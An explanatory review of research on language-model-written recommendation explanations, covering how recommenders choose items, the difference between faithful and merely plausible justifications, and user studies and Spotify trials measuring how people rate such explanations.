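# Explanations of recommendations written by language models: how useful people find them, and whether people notice when they are made up

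## What a recommendation explanation claims, and how it can be false

A recommender system is software that picks items such as films, songs, products or jobs for a person, using data about people and items. Many recommender systems show a short text beside each item, called a recommendation explanation, that gives a reason why the system chose the item or why it may suit the person. Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought" is a familiar example. Programmers long produced these texts from templates, which are fixed sentences with a gap for a title or a genre. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a new text for every user and item, and companies have begun to use them for this. Meta's *How Spotify is using Llama to create personalized recommendations* (2024) reports that Spotify uses Meta's language model Llama to write reasons for its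 music recommendations, and that listeners were four times more likely to engage with a creator's content when they got some context about why Spotify recommended it.

Research on recommendation explanations written by language models is still new. For *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models*, Said (2024) searched the computing literature published between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and November 2024. Of the 232 articles found, only six met the review's criteria.

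Three questions about recommendation explanations need separate answers: whether people find them useful, whether they are true, and whether people notice when they are false. Separating these questions requires knowing what an explanation could be true or false about, which depends on how the system picked the item.

### How a recommender picks an item

A recommender scores each item for each user and shows the user the items with the highest scores. In their primer *Recommender Systems*, Castells and Jannach (2023) group recommendation methods by the data they use to compute the scores.

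Collaborative filtering uses only the record of who rated, bought or watched what. The primer illustrates this with a small table of ratings by five users for five items. The first user has rated three of the items, and two other users' ratings match hers exactly wherever they overlap. Only one of these two neighbours has rated the fifth item, giving it a 5, and only the other has rated the fourth, giving it a 2. The system therefore predicts that the first user would give the fifth item a 5 and the fourth a 2, and it recommends the fifth. When several neighbours have rated the same item, the system averages their ratings, giving more weight to the more similar neighbours. The calculation uses no information about what the items are. Matrix factorization, a more elaborate form of collaborative filtering, learns a list of numbers for each user and each item from the same record and multiplies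 the two lists to get the score. These numbers usually don't correspond to anything a person could name.

Content-based methods compare the features of items a user has chosen before, such as their genre, tags and descriptions, with those of items she has not yet seen. They do not use data about other users.

Other recommenders use a knowledge graph, a network of facts that links films to their actors, directors and genres, and users to the films they have watched. The recommender follows these links from the user to a new film. In one example from *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), the user watched *Interstellar*, which has the genre "Drama Film", as does the recommended film, *Dark Water*. Unlike matrix factorization, this method provides a record of how the system reached the film.

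Commercial services combine these methods and then apply further rules, including marketing constraints, to the ranked list. So even a complete account of the scoring can leave out why the service showed an item.

### How a language model comes to write the reason

Usually, the language model has no part in choosing what to recommend. After the recommender makes its choice, the operator's software sends the language model a prompt, and the model returns a paragraph explaining the choice. What the model can truthfully write depends on what was in the prompt.

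Wardatzky and colleagues assembled their prompts from blocks. Every prompt gave the film's title and asked for a detailed explanation of at most one paragraph, written as if for the user. The optional blocks were a sample of up to 20 films from the user's history with short synopses, a description of how the recommender works and the path it had followed, a note on how much the user understands about recommenders, and a statement that the explanation should make the system more transparent. A prompt with none of the optional blocks contains no information about the user, so anything the explanation says about the user's taste is a guess.

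A fuller prompt need not contain the recommender's reason either. *X-KGRank* (Rajpurohit and Patel, 2026) describes a system in which a neural network trained on film ratings fixes the ranking. For the less popular half of the 3,704 films, the software then searches a knowledge graph for a path that connects the user to the film. If it finds no direct path, it tries a shared genre, then films that the same people have rated, and finally inserts a placeholder, "because the LLM always needs something to ground its prompt". For the popular half, it skips the search and relies on what the language model learned about the film in training. A path found this way may be real, but the software looked it up after the ranking was fixed. *From latent factors to language* (Manderlier and colleagues, 2025) observes that most methods that use language models share this after-the-fact design.

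Sometimes the language model is itself the recommender, as when a person asks a chatbot for a film and then asks why it chose that one. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own outputs, argues that this does not make the explanation more reliable, because the model produces it by the same process as the prediction, without access to information about how that process went. The paper adds that asking for an explanation may alter the choice.

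*Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality* (Balog and Radlinski, 2020) reserves "explanation" for an honest account of the mechanism that produced the suggestion. It calls a text a "justification" if it gives a plausible reason why the user may be interested, whatever the mechanism was. The broader term "recommendation explanation" covers both. Said's review finds that language models tend to write justifications, which is not a problem in itself. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2012) points out that "It is a funny comedy" can help a person decide even if collaborative filtering chose the film. A justification becomes a problem when it uses the word "because", which implies that the reason given is what produced the suggestion.

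The gap between an explanation and the real reason for a recommendation is clearest when the recommender ignores the user. *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Oshchepkov and Tommasel, 2026) included a recommender that ranks songs only by how often everybody plays them. Template explanations for its picks, which could only say that a song was popular, scored 1.93 out of 5 on average. Explanations by a language model that had the user's profile and wrote in the voice of a music critic scored 4.18. The prompt described the method as following overall trends, but the model connected the songs to the user's known tastes, which made the explanations look personal. The scores came from another language model, so they do not show how people would react. One of the four scores was for "accuracy", which meant consistency with the user's known preferences. It rose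 from 2.76 to 4.62, which shows that an explanation can score high on this measure while giving a reason that had no influence on the choice.

### Untrue, unfaithful, or beside the point

Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, call an explanation misleading when it is both inaccurate and persuasive. They divide accuracy, or "broad truthfulness", into factuality and faithfulness. An explanation is factual if its claims about the item and the user are true, and faithful if the reason it states is the actual basis for the recommendation. A faithful explanation may simplify and leave out inessential steps, as long as it does not give the user a wrong idea of how the system works.

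Maes and colleagues illustrate an unfaithful explanation with a collaborative-filtering system that recommends *The Bourne Identity*. The user is told that it is an action film with a spy hero, like the James Bond and *Mission Impossible* films they prefer. This is factual, but the system compared users with one another and did not use plots, so a faithful explanation would be that people who liked those films liked this one too. The corrected sentence that Maes and colleagues propose still mentions action movies with a spy protagonist. That describes the films correctly, though a pure collaborative filter would have no data on protagonists.

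As an example of a factual error, they imagine a content-based system that recommends *The Bourne Identity* to somebody who likes *Casino Royale* "because it is also in Paris". They do not say which part is wrong, but it is presumably "also", since much of *The Bourne Identity* takes place in Paris, while the 2006 *Casino Royale* has scenes in Montenegro and Venice but none in Paris. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute the same error to the language model giving too much weight to the user's latest message and so misidentifying what drove the recommendation. On that reading, the explanation is unfaithful as well as untrue, and the two faults will often occur together.

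A hallucinated explanation makes at least one claim about the item or the user that no evidence supports. In a grounded explanation, evidence about the item, the user or the recommender supports every claim.

Wang (2026), in *Beyond Factual Correctness*, describes a failure that Maes and colleagues do not discuss. In what Wang calls preference inconsistency, an explanation gives a true feature of an item as a reason to choose it, although the user dislikes that feature or does not care about it. Wang also defines this formally in terms of item and user features. For example, a user has watched warm, funny, comforting films for years and avoided realistic depictions of suffering. The system suggests a prison drama with themes of hope and redemption, which might well suit her, but the explanation praises its realistic depiction of suffering. This describes the film accurately but falsely implies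 that she will count the suffering in its favour.

Preference inconsistency and unfaithfulness are independent. If the recommender did score the prison drama highly for its grimness, the explanation gives the true reason, and the fault lies in the recommendation. Wang lists "It's a popular movie" as another kind of failure, a generic explanation that is true but has nothing to do with the user. But if the recommender ranks by popularity, that is the only faithful explanation it can give.

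### One sentence taken apart

Suppose a service shows this sentence, a hypothetical example based on the path above: "Because you loved *Interstellar* and enjoy family dramas, we picked *Dark Water*, a drama about a mother and daughter in a leaking apartment." It contains at least six claims.

| Claim | About | Evidence it needs | Who holds that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dark Water* is a drama | the item | a catalogue entry | the service, and anyone who looks the film up |
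| It is about a mother and daughter in a leaking apartment | the item | a synopsis, or the film | the service, and anyone who has seen the film or looks it up |
| The user watched *Interstellar* | the user | a viewing log | the service and the user |
| She loved it | the user | a rating, or her word | the user; the service only if she rated it |
| She enjoys family dramas | the user | her actual taste | the user; the service has an estimate from her history |
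| These two facts led the system to *Dark Water* | the cause | the recommender's computation and any rules applied after it | the operator |

The path supports the claims that she watched *Interstellar* and that *Dark Water* is a drama. It contains nothing about love or families. Past behaviour is weak evidence of liking anyway, since people finish films and buy products that disappoint them. The causal claim is half right, because *Interstellar* did lead the system to *Dark Water* through a shared genre, but her supposed fondness for family dramas did not.

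The user is well placed to check the claims about herself. She knows whether she loved *Interstellar*, and a viewer who remembers *Casino Royale* could catch the slip about Paris. She is also the best judge of a preference-inconsistent reason, because she knows her own taste. The claims about *Dark Water* are harder for her to check because she has not seen it. She could look up the synopsis, though the explanation was meant to save her that effort, but she can test a claim about the film's mood or quality only by watching it.

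She cannot confirm the stated cause. The sentence on her screen could have been the same if the service had picked *Dark Water* through her neighbours' ratings or a marketing rule. She might spot a wrong cause if it rests on a taste she does not have, but even when the sentence describes her taste correctly, she cannot tell from it what the software did with that taste. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, discuss explanations of language-processing models in general. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human judges instead measure plausibility, meaning how convincing the explanation is. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, which fits the half-right cause above better than a verdict of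 true or false.

### What "useful" means, and how studies measure it

Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims an explanation can serve, and most later work has adopted the list. Balog and Radlinski turned each aim into a statement for people to rate.

| Goal | Tintarev and Masthoff's definition | What people rate in Balog and Radlinski's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | whether it helps them understand the basis of the recommendation |
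| Scrutability | Allow users to tell the system it is wrong | whether it would let them give feedback on how well the system understood their preferences |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | whether it helps them trust the recommendation |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | whether it helps them determine how well they will like the film |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | whether it makes them want to watch the film |
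| Efficiency | Help users make decisions faster | whether it helps them decide faster |
| Satisfaction | Increase the ease of use or enjoyment | whether it would make it easier to pick a recommendation |

Effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction come closest to the ordinary sense of "useful". To find out which explanation best served satisfaction, Balog and Radlinski asked people to pick the most useful one. Persuasiveness mainly benefits the seller, and can reduce effectiveness if it leads people to choose films they end up disliking. Transparency and scrutability are the goals related to truth, but the list does not include factuality itself.

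People do not fully separate the seven goals when they rate explanations. In Balog and Radlinski's study, where crowd workers chose the films and wrote the explanations, ratings for persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency were correlated, while transparency and scrutability were somewhat less related to the rest. The study also included a plain film synopsis from a search engine, which didn't mention the user or the reason for the recommendation. When people judged one film at a time, the synopsis got the highest average for effectiveness (3.16 on a four-point scale) and the lowest for transparency (2.76). Those averages come from only 29 ratings, but they suggest that a text can help people choose a film without explaining anything about the recommender.

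In a stricter test of effectiveness, a person rates an item after reading the explanation, then tries the item and rates it again. The smaller the gap between the two ratings, the better the explanation prepared her. Tintarev and Masthoff ran such tests on films and cameras and found that tailoring explanations to the user's interests made them less effective, though it may have made people more satisfied. Perceived usefulness, which is what people say an explanation does for them, is therefore not the same as how much it helps them.

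Most studies of language-model explanations measure the perceived kind, because it takes only a questionnaire. Participants read an explanation and rate their agreement with statements such as "I am satisfied with the explanation", typically from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully agree"), and the researchers compare the average ratings for different kinds of explanation. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one kind. Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, ran an experiment like this with 759 people. Wardatzky and colleagues chose this design so that seeing one kind of explanation would not affect the ratings of the next. It needs more people, because some participants favour the ends of a scale and others the middle, and random assignment evens out these habits only in reasonably large groups. In a within-subjects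 design, each participant sees every kind, so researchers can compare ratings from the same person, but participants can also guess what is being compared.

Both designs record participants' opinions, which don't establish facts about the explanation itself. Wardatzky and colleagues measured scrutability by asking participants how much they agreed that the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations. A participant can agree strongly and still fail to identify any.

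## People prefer explanations written by language models: the Lubos and Feng studies

People usually prefer a language model's explanation of a recommendation to a template explanation of the same recommendation. Sebastian Lubos and four colleagues published one of the first studies to find this in June 2024. Sasai (2025) describes the experiment in a slide deck that shares the paper's title, *LLM-generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*.

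### Llama 2 against templates

Lubos and colleagues built three simple film recommenders from public data and wrote a template for each. Every participant answered three common questions, and each recommender had one or two questions of its own.

| Recommender | How it picks a film | Reason the template gives | Extra ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | Compares the film's features with the user's tastes | Genres she likes, and similarity to films she liked before | Transparency, trust |
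| Item-based | Uses other people's ratings | Her ratings of certain films, and similar users' approval of this one | Efficiency |
| Knowledge-based | Follows wishes she has stated | The genre, director and actor she asked for | Persuasiveness, satisfaction with the film |

Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, wrote a competing explanation for each film. The researchers used the 13-billion-parameter version, with a different prompt for each recommender. The model did not help choose the films.

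The 97 participants were split into three groups, so only about 32 people judged each recommender. They rated the template and the Llama 2 text from 1 to 5 on how understandable each was, how satisfied they were with the recommendation, and how much the text helped them evaluate the film. They also chose which text they preferred, or neither, and those with a preference rated that text's clarity, creativity, detail, length and other characteristics.

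Participants clearly preferred the Llama 2 texts and rated them higher on almost every question. They particularly valued the creativity, the detail and the attention to their own preferences, but gave the length a low rating. Participants rated these characteristics only for a text they had already chosen, so the low rating came from people who preferred that text.

Participants chose between texts like these two, which both recommend *Legends of the Fall*. The template's 34 words list the genres the user likes (romance, drama, war and western) and mention that the film resembles others she liked. Llama 2's text has 68 words. Its first sentence names three of the four genres but leaves out the resemblance to earlier films, and the other 50 words describe the plot and praise the landscapes and storytelling. Llama 2's text tells the reader more about what the film is like, but the template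 explains more clearly and fully why the system picked it.

Participants did not rate whether the explanations were true, and this one contains a mistake. It says the film follows "two brothers", but there are three, one of whom dies in the First World War. A participant who had not seen the film would have had no reason to doubt it.

The templates were close to faithful by design, because each described the simple rule that had picked the film. People therefore preferred the texts that contained added material. The researchers gave the model no outside source, and Sasai suggests that the additions came from its background knowledge. Llama 2 is now very old, and a current model would be more likely to count the brothers correctly. The study is better evidence that people enjoy fluent, detailed explanations than of how often such explanations are wrong today.

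It also leaves open whether people liked the wording or the added content. A pilot with 25 people, *User Preferences for Large Language Model versus Template-Based Explanations of Movie Recommendations* (2024), had a design that could separate the two. In one version, the language model only rephrased the template. In another, it received part of the knowledge graph and had to infer the reason from it. Participants tended to prefer the language model's texts, but their ratings varied too much for such a small group to give a conclusive result, and their preferences don't show whether the texts were true.

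### Generic and history-based explanations

Feng and colleagues ran a much larger experiment and registered their plan in advance. They compared two kinds of explanation written by GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, with no explanation. They did not test explanations made from templates.

Participants first ticked the films they had seen on a list of ten popular ones. For each of these, GPT-4 Turbo had already recommended another film. If a participant had seen that one too, the software moved to the next recommendation, up to four in a row, and the participant rated the first film they had not seen. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. The first group got no explanation, and the second got a generic explanation about the recommended film alone. The third got a history-based explanation, which the paper calls "contextualized", that linked the film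 to those the participant had watched.

The history-based explanation of *Ready Player One*, for example, compares its contest to *The Hunger Games* and its virtual world to *Jumanji*. Longer explanations may get higher ratings, but both kinds were limited to 100 words and were similar in length, so length cannot explain a difference between them. Tone might explain one, because the generic explanation of *Interstellar* calls it "a space burrito packed with sci-fi goodness", while the history-based one is a fairly ordinary blurb. If those examples are typical, some people may have reacted to the jokes.

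Participants used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with Balog and Radlinski's seven statements. They also said how helpful the recommendation was and how willing they were to watch the film. Feng and colleagues averaged most of the answers into three scores, which they called "needs": cognitive (transparency, trust and scrutability), affective (persuasiveness and satisfaction) and utilitarian (effectiveness, efficiency and helpfulness).

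| Measure | No explanation | Generic | History-based | Estimated effect of history-based over none (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive needs | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 | 0.418 (0.102) |
| Affective needs | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 | 0.166 (0.100) |
| Utilitarian needs | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 | 0.165 (0.097) |
| Willingness to watch | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 | 0.277 (0.127) |

The last column comes from a regression that accounts for each of the 759 participants giving several of the 2,740 ratings. Chance is an unlikely explanation for an effect if the effect is at least about twice its standard error. The gain in cognitive needs is well above that threshold. The gain in willingness to watch is just above it, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.53 points. The other two effects are below it.

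Feng and colleagues also ran simpler tests that treated every rating as independent, and in those tests all four gains over no explanation were significant. In line with these results, the published paper's summary says that history-based explanations better address "cognitive and affective needs". The summary of their January 2025 preprint had reported "limited benefits" for affective and utilitarian needs and called this a concern. The regression results fit that earlier summary better, and the published discussion section still describes the explanations as insufficient for both affective and utilitarian needs.

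Generic explanations had no measurable benefit. People who read them were less willing to watch the film than people who read no explanation, although this difference was just short of significance in the regression. The difference almost disappeared (4.58 against 4.62) when the researchers repeated the experiment with 140 people and explanations by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the evidence that generic explanations make people less willing to watch is weak. In the repeat, history-based explanations again had the highest averages on all four measures, but none of their estimated effects was significant with so few participants.

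All these results rest on a small number of texts. Ten starting films with four recommendations each give at most 40 history-based explanations, which hundreds of people read. The regression accounts for how generously each person rates but not for differences in quality between explanations, so the standard errors probably understate the uncertainty.

Scores were also surprisingly high among people who saw no explanation. They averaged 4.94 on cognitive needs, although one of the three statements they rated was that "the text" helped them understand what the recommendation was based on. They may have been rating the short plot summary that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for every film. In the interviews, many participants said they had judged the film and the explanation together, despite instructions to judge only the explanation. The ratings show this too, since people were 0.415 points less willing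 to watch a comedy than an adventure film, a bigger difference than the history-based explanation made.

### Who gained most, and when references became too much

Feng and colleagues report that the benefits were most pronounced among engaged users, meaning those who watch many films and already find recommender systems useful, but their regression does not test this. It shows that these users gave higher ratings on every measure with all three groups pooled, including the one that got no explanation. They might rate everything higher regardless of the explanation. Testing whether they gained more from history-based explanations would require a term for the interaction between engagement and explanation type, which the regression lacks.

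Their finding that more references to past films improve ratings has a similar flaw. Ratings rose with the number of films in the history behind a recommendation, by about 0.05 for cognitive needs and 0.10 for willingness to watch. But the regression counts those films in all three groups, although only the history-based explanations mentioned them. Participants with longer histories had also already seen more of the films GPT-4 Turbo suggested, which could be a sign that its picks suited them. The regression cannot separate this from the effect of the references.

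In the 30 interviews, a 20-year-old woman said the link between the new film and films she had watched motivated her most. Others found some explanations redundant or too detailed, and one man said, "Sometimes too much is overwhelming." The researchers had capped the references at four films to keep the reading manageable, and the 2025 preprint warned that references to past preferences can feel excessive if overused. The interviews don't establish how many references are too many, and people evidently differ, since some wanted more detail to help them decide.

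Another woman, aged 29, trusted the explanation because it named films she had seen and "had true things about the characters". This is a sensible check, but accurate remarks about films she knows are weak evidence that the explanation is right about a film she has not seen.

Feng and colleagues checked that every recommended film existed by looking up its title in data from IMDb, the online film database. Two experts also read the texts to make sure they were consistent and of "fair quality". Their reading probably caught gross errors, but it is not the same as testing each claim about each film. The paper gives no count of false claims.

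An expert also couldn't have known whether a comparison suited the person who would read it. The software recorded what participants had watched, but not whether they liked it. The prompt then instructed GPT-4 Turbo to highlight how the film "directly appeals" to that history, so the model had to find a connection even if there wasn't a good one. One history-based explanation describes *Interstellar* as having the "raw survival instinct" of *Gladiator* and action sequences like those in *Mad Max: Fury Road*. These comparisons poorly fit a film about space travel and a father's separation from his daughter, and a viewer who hated *Mad Max* would take the second as a reason not to watch. Feng and colleagues warn that language models treat watching a film as liking it, and that users may lose trust when an explanation attributes tastes to them that they don't have.

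### What happened when Spotify added explanations

Companies can observe what people do after reading an explanation, which is stronger evidence than a stated intention. The best-known figure, reported by Meta, is a fourfold rise in engagement at Spotify. ZenML, a software company that collects case studies of language models in commercial use, summarises Spotify's own research page more cautiously. It says engagement was up to four times higher in some cases, with the strongest effect for niche content.

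It makes sense that niche music would benefit most, since almost any sentence about an unknown artist adds information. According to *Contextualized Recommendations*, a set of online notes about Spotify's work, listeners traditionally had only the cover art to go on when deciding whether to try something new.

The same notes call Spotify's trials A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions to randomly chosen users. ZenML calls them "online tests", and Meta does not describe the design. The comparison was probably randomised, but the size of the effect is hard to judge from a ratio alone. A fourfold increase could be from 0.1% to 0.4% of users clicking, or from 10% to 40%. The trials also compared some explanation with none, so they do not show that listeners respond better to a language model's sentence than to a template.

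Spotify's editors wrote "golden examples" for the model to imitate and gave feedback on its output, correcting factual mistakes, wrong attributions to artists and lapses in tone. Spotify also tested the model on scenarios designed to make it fail. This is more checking than Lubos and colleagues' participants could do, but Spotify did not report an error rate with the fourfold figure, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the explanations that drew the most clicks were also accurate.

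Checking by hand becomes harder as the number of texts grows. Spotify's *Inside the Archive*, from March 2026, describes how the company produced over a billion short reports about memorable days in users' listening during 2025. These recaps did not recommend anything, but they raise the same problem, because human reviewers could read only a tiny fraction of them. Spotify had language models judge a sample of the reports, added human review, and used the findings to revise the prompt.

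Spotify also reports A/B tests of audiobook recommendations in *Contextualizing Spotify's Audiobook List Recommendations with Descriptive Shelves* (2025). A language model labelled each book by topic, and the software grouped the books into shelves with titles such as "Uplifting Women's Fiction", which serve as very short explanations. Engagement rose, but the new shelves changed which books appeared together as well as the titles above them, so the tests don't measure how much the titles contributed. Engagement also doesn't measure whether the labels were accurate, since a listener may click on a book that is on the wrong shelf.

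### From preferred to useful

The Lubos study only partly supports the conclusion that explanations by language models are more useful than the alternatives. Its participants said that the Llama 2 texts helped them evaluate the films, but those texts described the film and the templates did not. Balog and Radlinski's plain synopsis did well on effectiveness in the same way. A fairer comparison would have been between Llama 2 and the template with a synopsis attached. If people had liked that template just as much, the language model would have contributed only the synopsis, which a film catalogue can supply with less risk of errors about the plot.

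Feng and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. If all their participants saw the short plot summary, as seems likely, the generic explanation gave them up to 100 more words about a film they had already read about, and it brought no improvement. The connection to the user's own history did help, but it improved people's sense that they understood and trusted the recommendation much more than their sense that it helped them decide.

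Willingness to watch is a poor measure of usefulness, because a useful explanation should sometimes lower it. One man in the interviews disliked the films he was offered and said, "Felt like I understood the movies weren't for me." The explanation helped him decide against them, but his reluctance counts against it on the researchers' scale. Clicks are also a poor measure, because people click before they know whether they will like the song. Feng and colleagues' participants never watched the films, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra quarter-point of willingness would have led them to films they enjoyed.

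## ChatGPT explaining films it had not chosen: the Silva studies

Feng and colleagues explained only films that a language model had suggested. In *Leveraging ChatGPT for Automated Human-centered Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2023), Silva, Marinho and colleagues also had ChatGPT explain films drawn at random, so it had to give people reasons to watch films picked without regard to their tastes.

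### Two films chosen, two drawn at random

The experiment ran in June 2023 with 94 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant named three favourite films and three they disliked or hated. From these six titles, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model then used in ChatGPT, chose two films the person should watch and two to avoid. The software added two random films from a pool of 594, built from the 50 films with the most IMDb ratings in each genre. Each participant judged the four chosen films and the two random ones, which gave 564 sets of answers.

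GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote an explanation for each film. For half of them, the user-based explanations, the model was given the person's six titles and asked why someone with those preferences should watch the film. For the other half, the generic explanations, the prompt contained nothing about the person. Each explanation came from a separate request, so the model had no record of which films it had picked, and the prompts for those films had the same form as the prompts for the randomly drawn ones.

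A film recommended at random was not chosen to suit the user's tastes, so a text saying that it was would be unfaithful, even if it described the film and the tastes accurately. The model could avoid this because the prompt told it to explain why the person should watch the film, not why the system had chosen it. Silva and colleagues therefore call the texts justifications. But participants saw each text beside the poster of a recommended film, where a comparison with their favourites looks like the reason for the recommendation.

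*Leveraging Large Language Models for Recommendation and Explanation* (Silva, Said and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates similar software with a user who likes *The Lord of the Rings*, *Star Wars* and *Harry Potter*. The personalised text for *The Godfather* compares that film's themes of power, loyalty and family to the "epic battles and quests" in the other three. The generic text lists the same themes and names Marlon Brando and Al Pacino. Both texts describe *The Godfather* correctly, but the comparison is so loose that the model could have made it for almost any long drama, including one picked at random.

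### The choice of film mattered more than the explanation

Participants rated their agreement with four statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper shows the average ratings only in bar charts, but it reports the differences between conditions as regression estimates, in points on that scale.

| Measure | What participants rated | Random films compared with ChatGPT's picks | User-based texts compared with generic ones |
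|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | whether they would enjoy the film | −0.53 | not compared |
| Effectiveness | whether the text helps them determine how well they will like the film | −0.37 | −0.10, not significant |
| Personalization | whether the text resonates with aspects of films they like | −0.80 | no significant difference for ChatGPT's picks; higher for random films |
| Persuasiveness | whether the text is convincing | −0.47 | −0.27 for ChatGPT's picks, not significant |

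All four differences between random films and ChatGPT's picks were highly significant. A better match with people's tastes may not fully explain them, because GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended films with high IMDb scores more often (a correlation of 0.47), and most people would probably enjoy those films more anyway.

When ChatGPT had picked the film, naming participants' favourites did not make the text seem noticeably more personal. Silva and colleagues suggest that the film already reflected participants' taste, so even a generic text praised features they liked. The wording of the question also made this result more likely. Silva and colleagues asked whether the text resonated with aspects of films the participants liked, and a good synopsis of a well-chosen film would do that.

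References to people's favourites did more to make a recommendation seem personal when the film was random, even though those favourites had played no part in choosing it. The advantage of user-based texts over generic ones was 0.49 points larger for random films than for ChatGPT's picks. On the usual reading of such a regression, a generic text scored 0.80 points lower for a random film than for one of ChatGPT's, while a user-based text scored only about 0.31 lower. Some user-based texts for random films may have pointed out a real match, since a random popular film will sometimes suit a person, and the ratings do not show which matches were invented. The references did not make the texts for random films significantly more convincing or effective.

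### Films people already knew

Participants were unfamiliar with 25% of ChatGPT's picks and 49% of the random films. They expected to enjoy unfamiliar films 0.78 points less than familiar ones. Familiarity also changed how they rated the explanations.

Generic texts were 0.41 points less effective for unfamiliar films than for familiar ones, while user-based texts were about equally effective for both. User-based texts were 0.28 points less convincing than generic ones for familiar films, but the estimates imply that they were about 0.22 points more convincing for unfamiliar films. These differences between the two kinds of text are significant only at the 5% level. The researchers ran more than a dozen tests and reported no correction for multiple testing, so one or two of the significant results could be due to chance.

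Feng and colleagues found a benefit from history-based explanations, but Silva and colleagues mostly did not. Familiarity with the films may help explain this difference, since participants in the Feng study rated only films they had not seen.

User-based texts may have been less convincing for familiar films because people who know a film can tell when a comparison is forced. *Leveraging LLMs for Explainable Recommender Systems* (Silva, 2025), a master's dissertation that extends the experiment, quotes some weak comparisons. According to one text, the film "may not seem like it has much in common" with the ones the person listed, but there are reasons to enjoy it anyway. Another recommends the animated musical *Sing* by comparing it to the action fantasy *Sucker Punch*, on the grounds that *Sing* has a message about following your dreams.

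Silva used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to sort the sentences by type of argument. In generic texts, 64% of sentences argued from how good or bad the film is, and 27% made no argument, mostly stating facts about the film. User-based texts had fewer judgements of quality (26%) and more arguments from similarity or comparison (32%). These figures are approximate because Silva had no correctly labelled sentences to check GPT-4o's sorting against.

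Plain description also did well in *Towards Personality-Aware Explanations for Music Recommendations Using Generative AI* (Alves, Jannach and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 348 people saw six explanations by GPT-4o, each for a song whose title and artist were hidden. Five were written to appeal to a particular personality trait, and the sixth described features such as rhythm and instrumentation. People chose the descriptive one most often, although its average quality rating (4.35 out of 5) was almost the same as that of the best personality-based text (4.34).

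When explaining why to avoid a film, user-based texts were 0.32 points less effective and 0.36 less convincing than generic ones. Silva and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT tended to avoid criticism. In one of the dissertation's examples, ChatGPT advises a fan of *Bohemian Rhapsody* against watching *Cats*. It first infers that the person likes films with a strong musical element, which is a reason to watch *Cats*, and then suggests that they may not like its style of music.

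The researchers did not ask participants whether the explanations were true, and did not check the texts for errors. Participants knew most of the films and could have caught some false claims, so the researchers missed an easy chance to find out whether people notice them.

### Convincing and helpful texts were often the same ones

Silva and colleagues also fitted a path model, which is a set of linked regressions. The researchers choose which measures may influence which others, and the model estimates how strongly. Satisfaction with the film, personalization and persuasiveness all predicted effectiveness. Persuasiveness was the strongest predictor, meaning that people who found a text convincing tended to say it helped them judge how well they would like the film.

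The model does not establish that being convinced caused people to feel helped. Each participant answered all the questions about a film on one page, so someone who already wanted to watch it may have agreed with everything. The researchers modeled persuasiveness as influencing personalization because the reverse fitted the data less well, but a better fit is weak evidence about which came first.

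The link still matters for false explanations because the study measured only perceived effectiveness. If people feel helped by whatever convinces them, a persuasive but made-up explanation could score as well on this question as a true one.

### Checking whether the cited favourites affected the choice

In the second part of the dissertation, Silva tested the faithfulness of explanations without participants, using GPT-4o and three models with downloadable weights: Meta's Llama 3 70B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. The models recommended films based on the preferences of the original 94 participants, songs for 100 Spotify playlists and books for 100 readers. Each model chose two items to recommend and two to avoid, then explained each choice in response to a separate prompt, which this time asked why the person had received the recommendation.

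The test uses a principle called Feature Importance Agreement, which Silva adapted from research on text classifiers. Under this principle, a preference that was important to the recommendation should be equally important in the explanation. The test is one of several for faithfulness, and it requires only a model's inputs and outputs.

To measure importance to the recommendation, the software asked the model for recommendations again using every possible subset of the user's preferences, and recorded whether the item still appeared. Six preferences have 64 subsets. From these results it calculated a Shapley value for each preference, a measure from game theory that divides a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. The value for preference *i* is

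φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

Here *n* is the number of preferences, and the sum runs over every subset *S* that does not contain *i*. The function *f* is 1 if the model recommends the item when given that subset, and 0 if it does not. *C*(n−1, |S|) is the number of these subsets that are the same size as *S*. The formula averages the change from adding the preference to subsets of each size, then averages across the sizes. A negative value means the preference made the recommendation less likely.

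A hypothetical user likes *Alien*, *Heat* and *Amélie*. The model recommends *Blade Runner* if its input includes *Alien* and at least one of the other two films, and not otherwise.

| Film | Effect when added to an empty list | Average effect when added to one other film | Effect when added to both others | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alien* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| *Heat* | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |
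| *Amélie* | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |

Suppose the explanation cites *Heat* and *Amélie* but not *Alien*. Silva counts a preference as important if its Shapley value is above 0.1, so all three films qualify. Precision, the share of cited preferences that are important, is 1. Recall, the share of important preferences that are cited, is 0.67. Neither score shows that *Alien*, the film left out, mattered most.

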